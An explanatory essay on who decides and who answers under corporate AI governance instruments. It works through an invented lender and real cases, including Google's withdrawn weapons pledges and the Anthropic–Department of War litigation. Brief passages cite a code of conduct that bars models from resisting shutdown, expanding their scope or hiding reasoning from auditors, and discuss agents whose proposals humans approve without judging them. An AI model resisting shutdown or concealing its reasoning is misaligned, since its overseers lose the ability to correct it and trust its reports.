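# AI governance committees, compliance checklists and ethics frameworks: who may decide and who answers

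## The three instruments, and the decisions someone has to make

Corporate AI governance is how a company directs and checks its own work with artificial intelligence. Companies rely mainly on three instruments. An ethics framework is a published set of values or use restrictions that a company says its AI work will follow. A compliance checklist is a list of requirements from a law, a standard or an internal policy, used to check an AI system or the company as a whole. An oversight committee is a board, management or external group that advises on, reviews or approves AI work.

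In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models, a recent example of an ethics framework. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) lists the code's four constraints: a model must never resist correction or shutdown, widen its scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors.

Canada's federal government uses a checklist called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. *Responsible AI by Design*, a set of lecture slides (Rudzicz, 2025), describes the steps. A department confirms that its system falls under the government's rules on automated decisions, then completes the assessment, which assigns an impact level from 1 to 4. At level 2 or above, at least one expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into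 use.

*Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) describes how the Australian Tax Office first left AI to its existing risk and strategy committees, then decided it needed something stronger and set up a Data and Analytics Governance Committee. Large companies such as Telstra and Microsoft also have dedicated bodies. Their usual work includes reviewing high-risk uses of AI and approving, escalating or rejecting them.

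A company can have an AI governance committee, a compliance checklist and an ethics framework and still leave its staff unsure who may make a given AI decision and who must answer for it. Decision authority is the recognised right to make a particular decision that others must act on. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Spink and Davis cite an Australian survey, the Responsible AI Index 2025, in which 77 per cent of organisations rated themselves capable of designing and building responsible AI, but only 25 per cent had clearly designated roles for it. A third of respondents reported an AI risk or governance committee, so committees seem to have been somewhat more common than designated roles. These figures are self-reported and do not show how many organisations had a committee but no designated roles. The instruments also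 vary. Some committees can stop a release, and some standards require a company to assign roles. To find out how far an instrument settles who decides and who answers, a company has to test it against particular decisions.

### Decisions about AI, and decisions made by or with it

People make decisions about AI when they adopt, configure, release or stop a system, or go ahead despite a known remaining risk (risk acceptance). Decisions made by or with AI concern single cases, such as whether an applicant gets a loan or whether an AI agent sends a payment. An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions in other systems, such as changing files or sending payments.

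The two kinds are easy to confuse. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual's argument that a computer must never make a management decision because it can never be held accountable. It is arguable whether refusing one loan is a management decision, but choosing to let software issue refusals clearly is one, and people make that choice.

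*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) builds a formal model on the same distinction. The model optimises how much authority the organisation gives to the AI's recommendation, relative to its validated processes, internal controls and appetite for risk. It does not try to improve the recommendation itself. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a given credit score counts as a final refusal, a warning to a human reviewer or one item in a file.

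Configuration matters more with agents. Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that agents leave an organisation's power relations intact but shift the main leverage to whoever controls an agent's objective and the limits of its permissions. A company should therefore govern that control as a form of authority in its own right. The argument is conceptual, and Shariff had planned a pilot of the proposed measurements but not yet run it.

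### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender receives 200,000 loan applications a year and scores them with a model bought from an outside company. That company is the model's provider, and the lender, which uses the model in its own work, is the deployer. The model declines applications that score below a cut-off. The borderline cases, 10 per cent or 20,000 a year, go to four human reviewers, and the model passes the rest.

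Between purchase and shutdown the lender's people have at least eleven kinds of decision to make.

| Decision | What someone has to settle | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | Whether to buy the model and use it for lending at all | All 200,000 a year |
| Set the cut-off | The score below which the model declines | All 200,000 a year |
| Set the borderline band | Which scores go to a reviewer | 20,000 a year at present |
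| Instruct the reviewers | When a reviewer may depart from the model's score | 20,000 a year |
| Accept a risk | Whether to go ahead although, for example, the model predicts poorly for people with short credit histories | Everyone in that group |
| Release | When the model starts to score live applications | All from that date |
| Decide a borderline case | Whether one applicant gets a loan | One |
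| Reverse a refusal | Whether to overturn a decision after a complaint | One, or many if the complaint exposes a general fault |
| Take an update | Whether to accept the provider's new version, and what to test first | All later ones |
| Stop | Whether to suspend the model while it is in use | All until it restarts |
| Retire | When to shut the model down for good, and how to finish pending applications | All later ones |

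The automatic refusals have no row of their own because they follow from the cut-off, and nobody decides them one by one. Updates are easy to overlook because they arrive after the purchasing department has finished its work. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, an opinion piece from November 2026, Houlihan points out that an assessment made before an AI feature existed may reveal little about that feature's risks. Houlihan adds that someone must be responsible for the decision to reassess a service when its capabilities change.

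Suppose now that someone raises the cut-off so that the model declines a further 3 per cent of the year's 200,000 applications. That one change decides 6,000 cases a year, while each reviewer, with an equal share of the borderline cases, decides 5,000. The setting may therefore matter more than any single review. However, fewer than 6,000 people may get a different result, because some might otherwise have gone to a reviewer who would have refused them anyway. The four reviewers together also still decide more than three times as many cases as the change does.

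Real lenders face the same choice. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a US bank regulator's guide for its examiners, notes that each bank decides where scores enter its lending process and sets cut-off scores according to how much risk it is willing to carry. A cut-off is therefore a management decision, even when it looks like a technical parameter, and two banks could buy the same model and refuse different people.

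The public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis traced this shift in the Dutch student grants office in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), well before the current generation of AI. Officials there once had wide leeway to judge each student's circumstances. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, and as they took over more of the work, it had to turn its judgements into formal rules. In the agencies that automated the most, system analysts and software designers became the key actors, although they never met an applicant.

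*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) gives later figures from the Dutch tax authority. A computer decides about 90 per cent of 11 million tax returns a year, and a set of fraud-risk rules picks out the remainder for officials. The invented lender splits its work in the same proportion. The paper also reports research that complicates its account. Jorna and Wagenaar found in 2007 that operational staff kept some freedom of interpretation, and that automation had hidden this discretion, not moved it as others had thought. Staff can still influence a result through the information they enter into the system, so the lender would need to watch what its reviewers do as well as the cut-off.

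### Who does what within one decision

Several people usually have a hand in something like the cut-off, and a single word such as "decides" hides the differences between them. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split a decision into four steps:

- **Initiation**: someone draws up a proposal.
- **Ratification**: someone chooses which proposals to carry out.
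- **Implementation**: someone carries them out.
- **Monitoring**: someone measures how the people involved performed and rewards them accordingly.

At the lender, an analyst proposes a higher cut-off, the head of credit risk approves it, an engineer changes the setting, and somebody later compares refusals, defaults and complaints with what the analyst predicted. The head of credit risk has decision authority. The analyst's proposal is not binding, and the engineer has to act on the approval.

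Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation together "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that organisations separate the two when the people making important decisions do not bear most of the resulting financial gains and losses, because such people may act in their own interest at the owners' expense. Separation means that no individual has exclusive rights of both management and control over the same decision. It also lets people with detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on propose and carry out decisions, while others approve and check them. In a small firm where a few people hold both the knowledge and the shares, combining all four steps can be more efficient. In a large firm, the board delegates most of the management and much of the control, but keeps the right to ratify and monitor major policies and to hire, fire and pay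 the top managers.

The theory is about protecting owners, so it offers limited help to the lender's applicants, who hold no shares. A cut-off that treats some applicants unfairly might suit the shareholders, and separating the four steps would not expose the unfairness unless someone with a control role had to consider the applicants' interests.

Stopping a system is a separate decision with its own proposal and approval, and that process can be too slow when a model is making errors on live applications. Stop authority is the right to halt or reverse an AI system's use without first getting someone else's agreement. In Fama and Jensen's terms, one person can stop the system without prior ratification, but others can still review the decision afterwards.

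AI systems can now take on some of the steps themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which discusses companies whose agents do AI research, distinguishes letting agents choose research questions and experiments from letting them authorise go/no-go decisions. This is close to the distinction between initiation and ratification. The paper proposes that companies disclose which go/no-go decisions they will not delegate, and how they ensure that human approvers form their own judgement of an agent's proposal. Someone who approves every proposal without judging it keeps the right to decide (formal authority) but loses effective control over the outcome (real authority).

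### What it takes to answer for a decision

The four steps show who acts, but not who has to explain the action to whom. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European governance, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

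Scholars have disagreed about whether this definition should include consequences, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction separates being called to account from volunteering information. The forum does not have to punish anyone. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, disciplinary action or the forum's veto of the actor's decision, or informal, such as damaging publicity. Another body may impose them. For example, an ombudsman often exposes a fault and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

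Much of what companies call accountability does not meet the definition. Transparency alone does not, because publishing information, such as a web page explaining how the lender's model works, does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. Consulting people in advance does not either, because it informs a decision that nobody has yet had to justify. The lender's head of credit risk answers for the cut-off only if, for instance, a board committee can call her in, question her figures and then reverse the change or reduce her bonus.

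In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation or official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. A company that lists accountability among its values has committed itself to the virtue but may not have the mechanism.

Writers use "answerability" differently, which can mislead, though the disagreement is mostly over labels. As defined above, answerability includes the consequences and so matches Bovens's accountability. Other writers use the word only for explanation. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it for the first step, in which the actor gives reasons and debate follows. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly write that a record alone provides answerability but not accountability, because accountability also requires that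 the explanation be able to lead to correction, remedy, institutional change or sanction.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) turns Bovens's conditions into a scale for rating AI governance arrangements. An arrangement is strong when information, debate and judgement all work, the forum is independent and enforcement has actually happened. It is strained when, for example, the forum depends on what the actor reports about itself, and failing when one of the conditions is absent. If the lender's board committee saw only figures that the credit team had prepared, the arrangement would be strained even if the committee had a formal power to punish.

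Authority and answerability can also be separate. The provider's default cut-off might stay in place because nobody at the lender ever chose another, and it would then determine the outcome of thousands of applications without anyone having exercised authority over it. A chief executive might also have to answer to a regulator for a cut-off she never saw. Bovens describes a related difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what. By Rudzicz's test, a company that cannot name one person responsible for a consequential decision has a governance process but no accountability. That is stricter than Bovens, who allows the accountable actor to be a whole organisation.

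### Five questions for each instrument

The four steps and the relation between actor and forum lead to five questions, which apply equally to a framework, a checklist and a committee:

1. Which decision does it cover?
2. Who may make that decision?
3. Who may stop or reverse it?
4. Who settles a disagreement?
5. Who answers to whom, and with what consequence?

The answer about coverage has to name a specific decision, such as raising the cut-off, rather than a topic such as "responsible lending". The power to stop needs a separate answer from the power to decide, because the head of credit risk approved the new cut-off and so has a reason to defend it. A third answer has to cover disagreements. If the sales director wants more loans approved and the compliance officer wants the model suspended, an engineer who knows only that both have a say still doesn't know what to do. Fama and Jensen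 give part of the job of settling disagreements to outside directors, who arbitrate between a company's own managers, but few disputes about a setting will reach the board.

Rosenbacke and colleagues put similar questions to frontier AI laboratories, which build the most capable models, and to companies that use such models in their own decisions. They ask who inside can say no, who answers for saying yes, and what outside checkers can do when they disagree. They accept an answer only if it contains an identifiable decision owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has. Even a well-drafted rule can fall well short of that standard. They regard Microsoft AI's ban on resisting shutdown as the right rule for a model, but note that it doesn't specify who holds the switch or who decides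 to use it.

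## What an ethics framework settles and what it leaves open

A published ethics framework names values and rules out some uses, which gives people a text they can cite. An engineer told to do something the framework rules out has a reason to refuse beyond her own opinion, and a journalist can compare the company's promises with its conduct.

Organisations published many AI ethics guidelines in the late 2010s. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 84 of them. About two thirds came from the United States (20), the European Union's institutions and member states (19), the United Kingdom (14) and Japan (4). The issuers included Microsoft, the engineers' association IEEE, an expert group advising the European Commission and a trade union federation. A company's own framework could assign roles inside the company, but guidelines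 from a union or an expert group cannot, because the issuer does not run the company.

### Principles without a profession

Many of the guidelines resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. The European expert group, for example, proposed respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Mittelstadt argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that the resemblance is falsely reassuring, because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

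- **A common aim, with legal duties attached**: doctors have to promote their patients' interests. A private AI developer owes its main duties to shareholders, and nobody has the patient's place in its decisions.
- **A professional history**: doctors have revised their codes over generations, often after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and share no comparable account of good conduct.
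- **Proven methods for putting principles into practice**: ethics committees, professional boards and precedents help doctors with hard cases. Clinicians seldom cite the principles themselves and work mostly from institutional policies that reflect them.
- **Means of enforcement**: professional bodies and the law can punish a doctor who breaks the rules.

The missing methods bear most directly on who decides. Someone has to turn "fairness" into a norm, and the norm into a technical requirement. Mittelstadt points out that each step involves a new value judgement that needs its own justification. Wide agreement on the principle does not carry over to the requirement. If the framework assigns this work to nobody, developers do it as they see fit, and may in practice decide what fairness means in the product without formal authority to do so.

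Hospitals also face financial pressure, and medical codes have not prevented every abuse. Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation stops hospitals from putting money before patients' vital interests, whereas the rules on AI in 2019 were patchy. The point about AI rules is now dated, because several governments have since passed laws on AI. It also applies less to a bank than to most software companies, because examiners already look at how a bank uses credit scores.

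### Accuracy against equal approval rates

Suppose the invented lender's framework promises accurate models and fair treatment for every group of applicants. Of its 200,000 applicants a year, 150,000 are long-settled residents and 50,000 are recent arrivals, who tend to have short credit histories. For simplicity, assume that the score alone decides each application and that the lender has money for 120,000 loans. It can apply one cut-off score to everyone or set a separate one for each group so that both groups have the same approval rate.

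| | One cut-off | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Long-settled residents approved | 99,000 (66%) | 90,000 (60%) |
| Recent arrivals approved | 21,000 (42%) | 30,000 (60%) |
| Total loans | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Expected defaults | 3,600 | 4,140 |

Equal rates move 9,000 loans from residents to arrivals. If 8 per cent of the residents who lose out would have defaulted, and 14 per cent of the arrivals who replace them default, the lender can expect 9,000 × (0.14 − 0.08) = 540 more defaults. It also refuses 540 more people who would have repaid. That makes 1,080 extra mistakes, so accuracy, the share of applicants the lender sorts correctly, falls by about half a percentage point.

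The head of credit risk prefers one cut-off and cites the framework's promise of accuracy, while the compliance officer wants equal rates and cites its promise of fairness. The head of credit risk can cite fairness too, since one cut-off treats two people with the same score alike. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally disagree about what it requires. Both officers are following the framework, but it doesn't specify which of them chooses.

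Better evidence could narrow the disagreement. The model may predict poorly for people with short credit histories, and if the additional arrivals default 9 per cent of the time, equal rates would lead to only 90 extra defaults. The lender could test this by approving a small sample of arrivals below the cut-off and tracking their repayments. Discrimination law in some countries may also forbid separate cut-offs. If equal rates would still lead to extra defaults, somebody has to decide how many to accept in exchange for equal access.

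### Whether reading a code changes choices

A framework that assigns no authority could still be useful if reading it changed what decision-makers chose. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, has this effect.

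They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked them to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas by picking one of two actions or "unsure". In one, a developer could copy data to a personal hard drive and work from home, or stay late at the office.

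The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. The result held when the researchers counted only the students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The comparison group had also read about ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general reminder. On the hard-drive vignette, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late, so the code could have improved few answers. On a vignette about collecting user data, 28 per cent of students with the code picked the first action, against 44 per cent without it, and a study this small could easily miss a real effect of that size. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did, and offered only two actions, while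 real dilemmas usually offer more. They cite earlier studies from other fields, several of which found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

One vignette drew on Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build such software, while students who did not mention it were more willing to. This suggests a vivid case may influence people more than a list of principles, although students who follow the news may differ from the rest in other ways.

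Participants in the vignettes made the decision themselves, but Volkswagen's engineers were not in that position. McNamara and colleagues recount that some engineers objected to their managers about the software but did not go to the authorities. A code of ethics could have given those engineers another argument, but not the power to stop the release.

### Unfinished assessments at a tax office

An organisation can publish its values and also have staff assess each system against them. The Australian Taxation Office, which set up the Data and Analytics Governance Committee, had a data ethics framework and accompanying assessments. The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025) examined how well these worked.

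In May 2024 the tax office had 43 AI models of its own in production. By August 2024, according to the Australian National Audit Office, 74 per cent of the tax office's models in production had no completed data ethics assessment, or about 32 models if the total had not changed. Models could therefore go into use, or stay in use, without a finished assessment, so the assessment was not working as a condition of release. The figure does not show that any model treated taxpayers badly.

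The trade publication Accounting Times reported a related finding, that the tax office had not defined roles and responsibilities for AI across the organisation. Although this link is an inference, the missing roles may help explain the missing assessments, since staff can easily leave a form unfinished if no specific person has to reject models that lack a completed one.

The tax office is a public body, and judging companies by its case may make them look better or worse than they are. Nobody publishes a comparable count for most firms. The auditor reports to parliament and made seven recommendations, all of which the tax office agreed to, so an outside forum could at least demand an explanation. A company that leaves its assessments unfinished may never have to explain why to anyone outside.

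### How Google withdrew its pledges

In 2018 Google faced protests over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), an account by a US privacy campaign group, reports that Google did not renew the contract and published AI Principles that included commitments not to develop weapons, certain surveillance systems or technologies that undermine human rights. Both steps followed the protests, so the episode cannot show that the written pledges, rather than the anger that led to them, kept Google out of military work.

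The pledges lasted until 4 February 2025. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Google had removed a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which covered weapons and other technologies likely to cause overall harm. The passage had also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). In its place, Google promised "appropriate human oversight", due diligence, and alignment with social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in a blog post that the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018 and the principles needed updating.

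There is a fair case for allowing such changes, since a company that could never revise its principles would be stuck with its first guesses about a new technology. Manyika and Hassabis also gave a substantive reason for Google's change, that democracies should lead in AI development. But the pledges were Google's own policy, so the company could drop them without anyone else's consent. The external advisory council it set up in 2019 had closed within days, long before the change.

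The 2025 wording also gives more authority within Google to whoever interprets it. An engineer could apply the earlier ban on weapons work to most projects without asking anyone, although someone still had to judge the marginal cases. The new text calls for "appropriate" oversight, and somebody has to decide what that means for each project.

Even so, the old text had some force when Google deleted it. Reporters could compare the two versions, and Google had to explain the change publicly. That is part of what Bovens requires of accountability, but the consequences were informal and depended on how long people paid attention. Mittelstadt had warned of this weakness, though he found some hope in the protests by Google's own staff. Some employees were still taking positions in March 2026, when Google and OpenAI staff, acting in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in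 its dispute with the US defence department.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put two of its restrictions into contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, has used special versions of Claude since March 2025. It accepted a usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. The policy permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those terms were in place, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

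In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

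#### Each side's claim to decide

The department argued that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how the military operates, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier's answer during an operation. The department also denied wanting the prohibited uses. DW quoted its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

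Anthropic's chief executive made the opposing case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose its contractors. He claimed only the right to decide what Anthropic will supply. He argued that current models are too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. He also objected to relying on the law alone to limit surveillance, because the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

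Deciding what to sell is different from directing an operation, so the two claims overlap less than the argument over a veto implies. Hegseth said the department had many other vendors, and a supplier has little power to veto anything if its customer can go elsewhere. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's refusal may protect nobody from surveillance if another company supplies the model. The department's objection is much stronger where the department already depends on one supplier and cannot replace it quickly.

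They also disagreed about who interprets the words. Two parties can agree on a prohibition and still disagree about how it applies to hard cases. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) noted that the dispute might depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". An Anthropic spokesperson told the magazine that the department's compromise wording came with legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

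There was also trouble over who could speak for Anthropic. Michael complained that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what the concern was or that the executive tried to stop anything, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Evidently the department could not tell from the usage policy whose objection would count as Anthropic's.

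#### Where the dispute stands

Two courts have ruled on different measures and reached different results. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the directives and a designation under a procurement statute were unlawful. The court found that they punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. It also said the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

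A separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that a panel upheld this exclusion on 25 September, finding that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, and the exclusion stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

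The courts have been judging how the government treated Anthropic after it refused to sell its AI without restrictions. Neither ruling gives Anthropic a right to control how the department uses AI or obliges the company to drop its restrictions. Anthropic may therefore refuse to sell, and the department may stop buying from it, but the government's power to penalise the company for refusing is still in dispute.

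### When principles bind

Defenders of ethics frameworks can reply that this shows only that principles are weak on their own. A company can write a principle into a contract, so that it can't change the principle without the other party's agreement, or give someone a veto over anything that breaches it.

Anthropic's case partly supports the reply. Google dropped its own pledges by editing a web page, but the department had to negotiate, and then threaten, to try to remove the two prohibitions. However, the contract bound the parties only while both still wanted the deal, and Anthropic had already bargained away most of its other restrictions. The terms were also hard to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit": Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model once the department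 has it. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic might never have known. The Americans whom the surveillance clause was meant to protect were not parties to the contract.

An internal veto avoids some of these problems because its holder can inspect the system before anyone uses it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes internal audits that check a model against the company's declared principles before deployment, starting with an analysis of how the model might fail to meet them. At the Australian tax office, such a check could have held back every new model that lacked an assessment, but only if someone had the authority to refuse release and used it, rather than leaving a product manager free to ignore the findings.

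The lender could bind itself in the same way. Its framework might state that approval rates for residents and arrivals may not differ by more than ten percentage points, and that the head of credit risk needs the compliance officer's written consent to exceed that limit. With 120,000 loans, the rates would be 62.5 per cent for residents and 52.5 per cent for arrivals. The change would move 5,250 loans to recent arrivals and add fewer than 315 expected defaults, because the first applicants to change places would be those nearest the cut-off, who differ least in risk. The engineer who sets the cut-offs would know what limit to meet, and the compliance officer could block a breach.

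The limit would still depend on who may change it. If the head of credit risk can amend the framework herself, she can raise the limit from ten points to twenty whenever it gets in her way. To prevent that, the lender would have to let only someone who does not answer for the lending figures amend the framework, and write down who that is.

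## What a compliance checklist settles and what it leaves open

The lender could easily turn its ten-point limit on the gap in approval rates into a checklist item: "Compare approval rates for residents and arrivals every month and file the result." At the end of the year, an auditor could ask for the twelve reports. If all twelve existed, the item would pass, and the lender could prove to a regulator that it had made the comparison each month.

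The pass would not prove that anyone acted in a month when the gap reached 13 points, or that ten points was a sensible limit. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, usually called ISO/IEC 42001, defines conformity and effectiveness separately. Conformity means fulfilling a requirement, and an audit means collecting evidence and judging it against set criteria. Effectiveness means how far planned activities achieved the planned results. According to a note in the standard, the measures a company takes to change a risk, called controls, may not have the intended effect.

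How much a checklist settles depends on what its items require. Many require a step, such as testing a model, and some require a result, such as a gap below ten points. An item can also require an assignment, such as naming the person who may suspend the model. Three texts that companies often turn into AI checklists require assignments: ISO/IEC 42001, the European Union's AI Act and a US government risk framework.

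### Who accepts a known risk

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to ensure that responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles are "assigned and communicated within the organization". It specifies only two responsibilities. Someone must make sure that the company's AI management system conforms to the standard, and someone must report to top management on how well that system performs. Neither responsibility includes any decision about a particular model. The company decides which other roles are relevant.

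Clause 6.1.3 of the standard comes closer to assigning decision authority. A company must obtain "approval from the designated management" for its plan to treat AI risks and for accepting the risks that remain. If the lender's assessment had found that the model predicts poorly for people with short credit histories, the lender could not conform to the standard unless a designated manager had accepted that risk.

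But the clause requires the company to designate someone and doesn't specify whom. The lender could pick the head of credit risk, who has lending targets to meet, or the compliance officer, who doesn't, and an auditor could pass either choice. The lender also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified lenders could reach opposite decisions about the same weakness in the same model.

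A company also chooses which of its activities the standard covers. If it includes only one part of the business, "top management" means whoever runs that part. The lender could earn a certificate for its fraud-detection team and leave the loan model out. The standard requires the company to document the scope, and a customer would have to read that scope statement to learn whether the loan model is covered.

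The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework lists desired outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One outcome under Govern is that roles and responsibilities for AI risk are documented and clear to staff. Another is that executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from developing and deploying AI systems.

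That wording specifies a level of seniority, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not. The company still chooses the executive, and taking responsibility for a decision is different from making it. The lender's chief executive might take responsibility for a risk that the head of credit risk had accepted months earlier. The framework's sentence also doesn't specify whether she has to answer to anyone for it. For release, the Manage function includes determining whether development or deployment should proceed, but it doesn't specify who decides.

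### Who can override or stop a system

NIST's framework also calls for companies to make someone responsible for switching off systems whose performance is inconsistent with their intended use, but again the company has to decide who that is.

The EU AI Act is binding law and describes the overseer's powers in more detail. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", so naming someone who has no power to act would not satisfy it.

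The deployer still chooses the overseers, and Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own staff. The invented lender might name its four reviewers, who can each override the model's score in borderline cases. They never see the automatic refusals, so a regulator could well object that nobody oversees most of what the model does. The lender might answer that a manager watches the overall figures. It would then need to decide whether that manager may suspend the model or only report a problem.

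Article 26 also obliges the deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think using it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. That duty falls on the company as a whole. A reviewer who spotted such a danger would know the lender had to stop the model, but not necessarily whether she was allowed to stop it herself. Neither article assigns the choice of cut-off to anyone.

Companies do not yet have to comply with either article. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety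 component in products under EU safety legislation. The EU delayed the duties so that technical standards and other support would be ready first.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2027 date applies to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Euronews (2025) gives assessing loan applications as an example of a high-risk use, so a lender in the EU has about a year left to prepare. A transitional rule in the Act may give some lenders longer, because a system already in use when the duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Such a lender could come under Articles 14 and 26 by accepting a redesigned version from the provider, which is another reason to know who may accept an update.

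### What New York City's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in operation since July 2023, so there is evidence of how companies respond to a legally required checklist. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers only employment, so it would affect the lender only as an employer.

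Suppose the lender is recruiting loan officers in New York and a scoring tool alone chooses who gets an interview.

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 120 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.75 |

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, here 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. For tools that only score people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

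US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. The lender would reach 0.8 by interviewing four more women. In a small group, a few people can change the ratio a lot, and the city's rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, found that published audits had omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios for this reason. Most were for indigenous groups.

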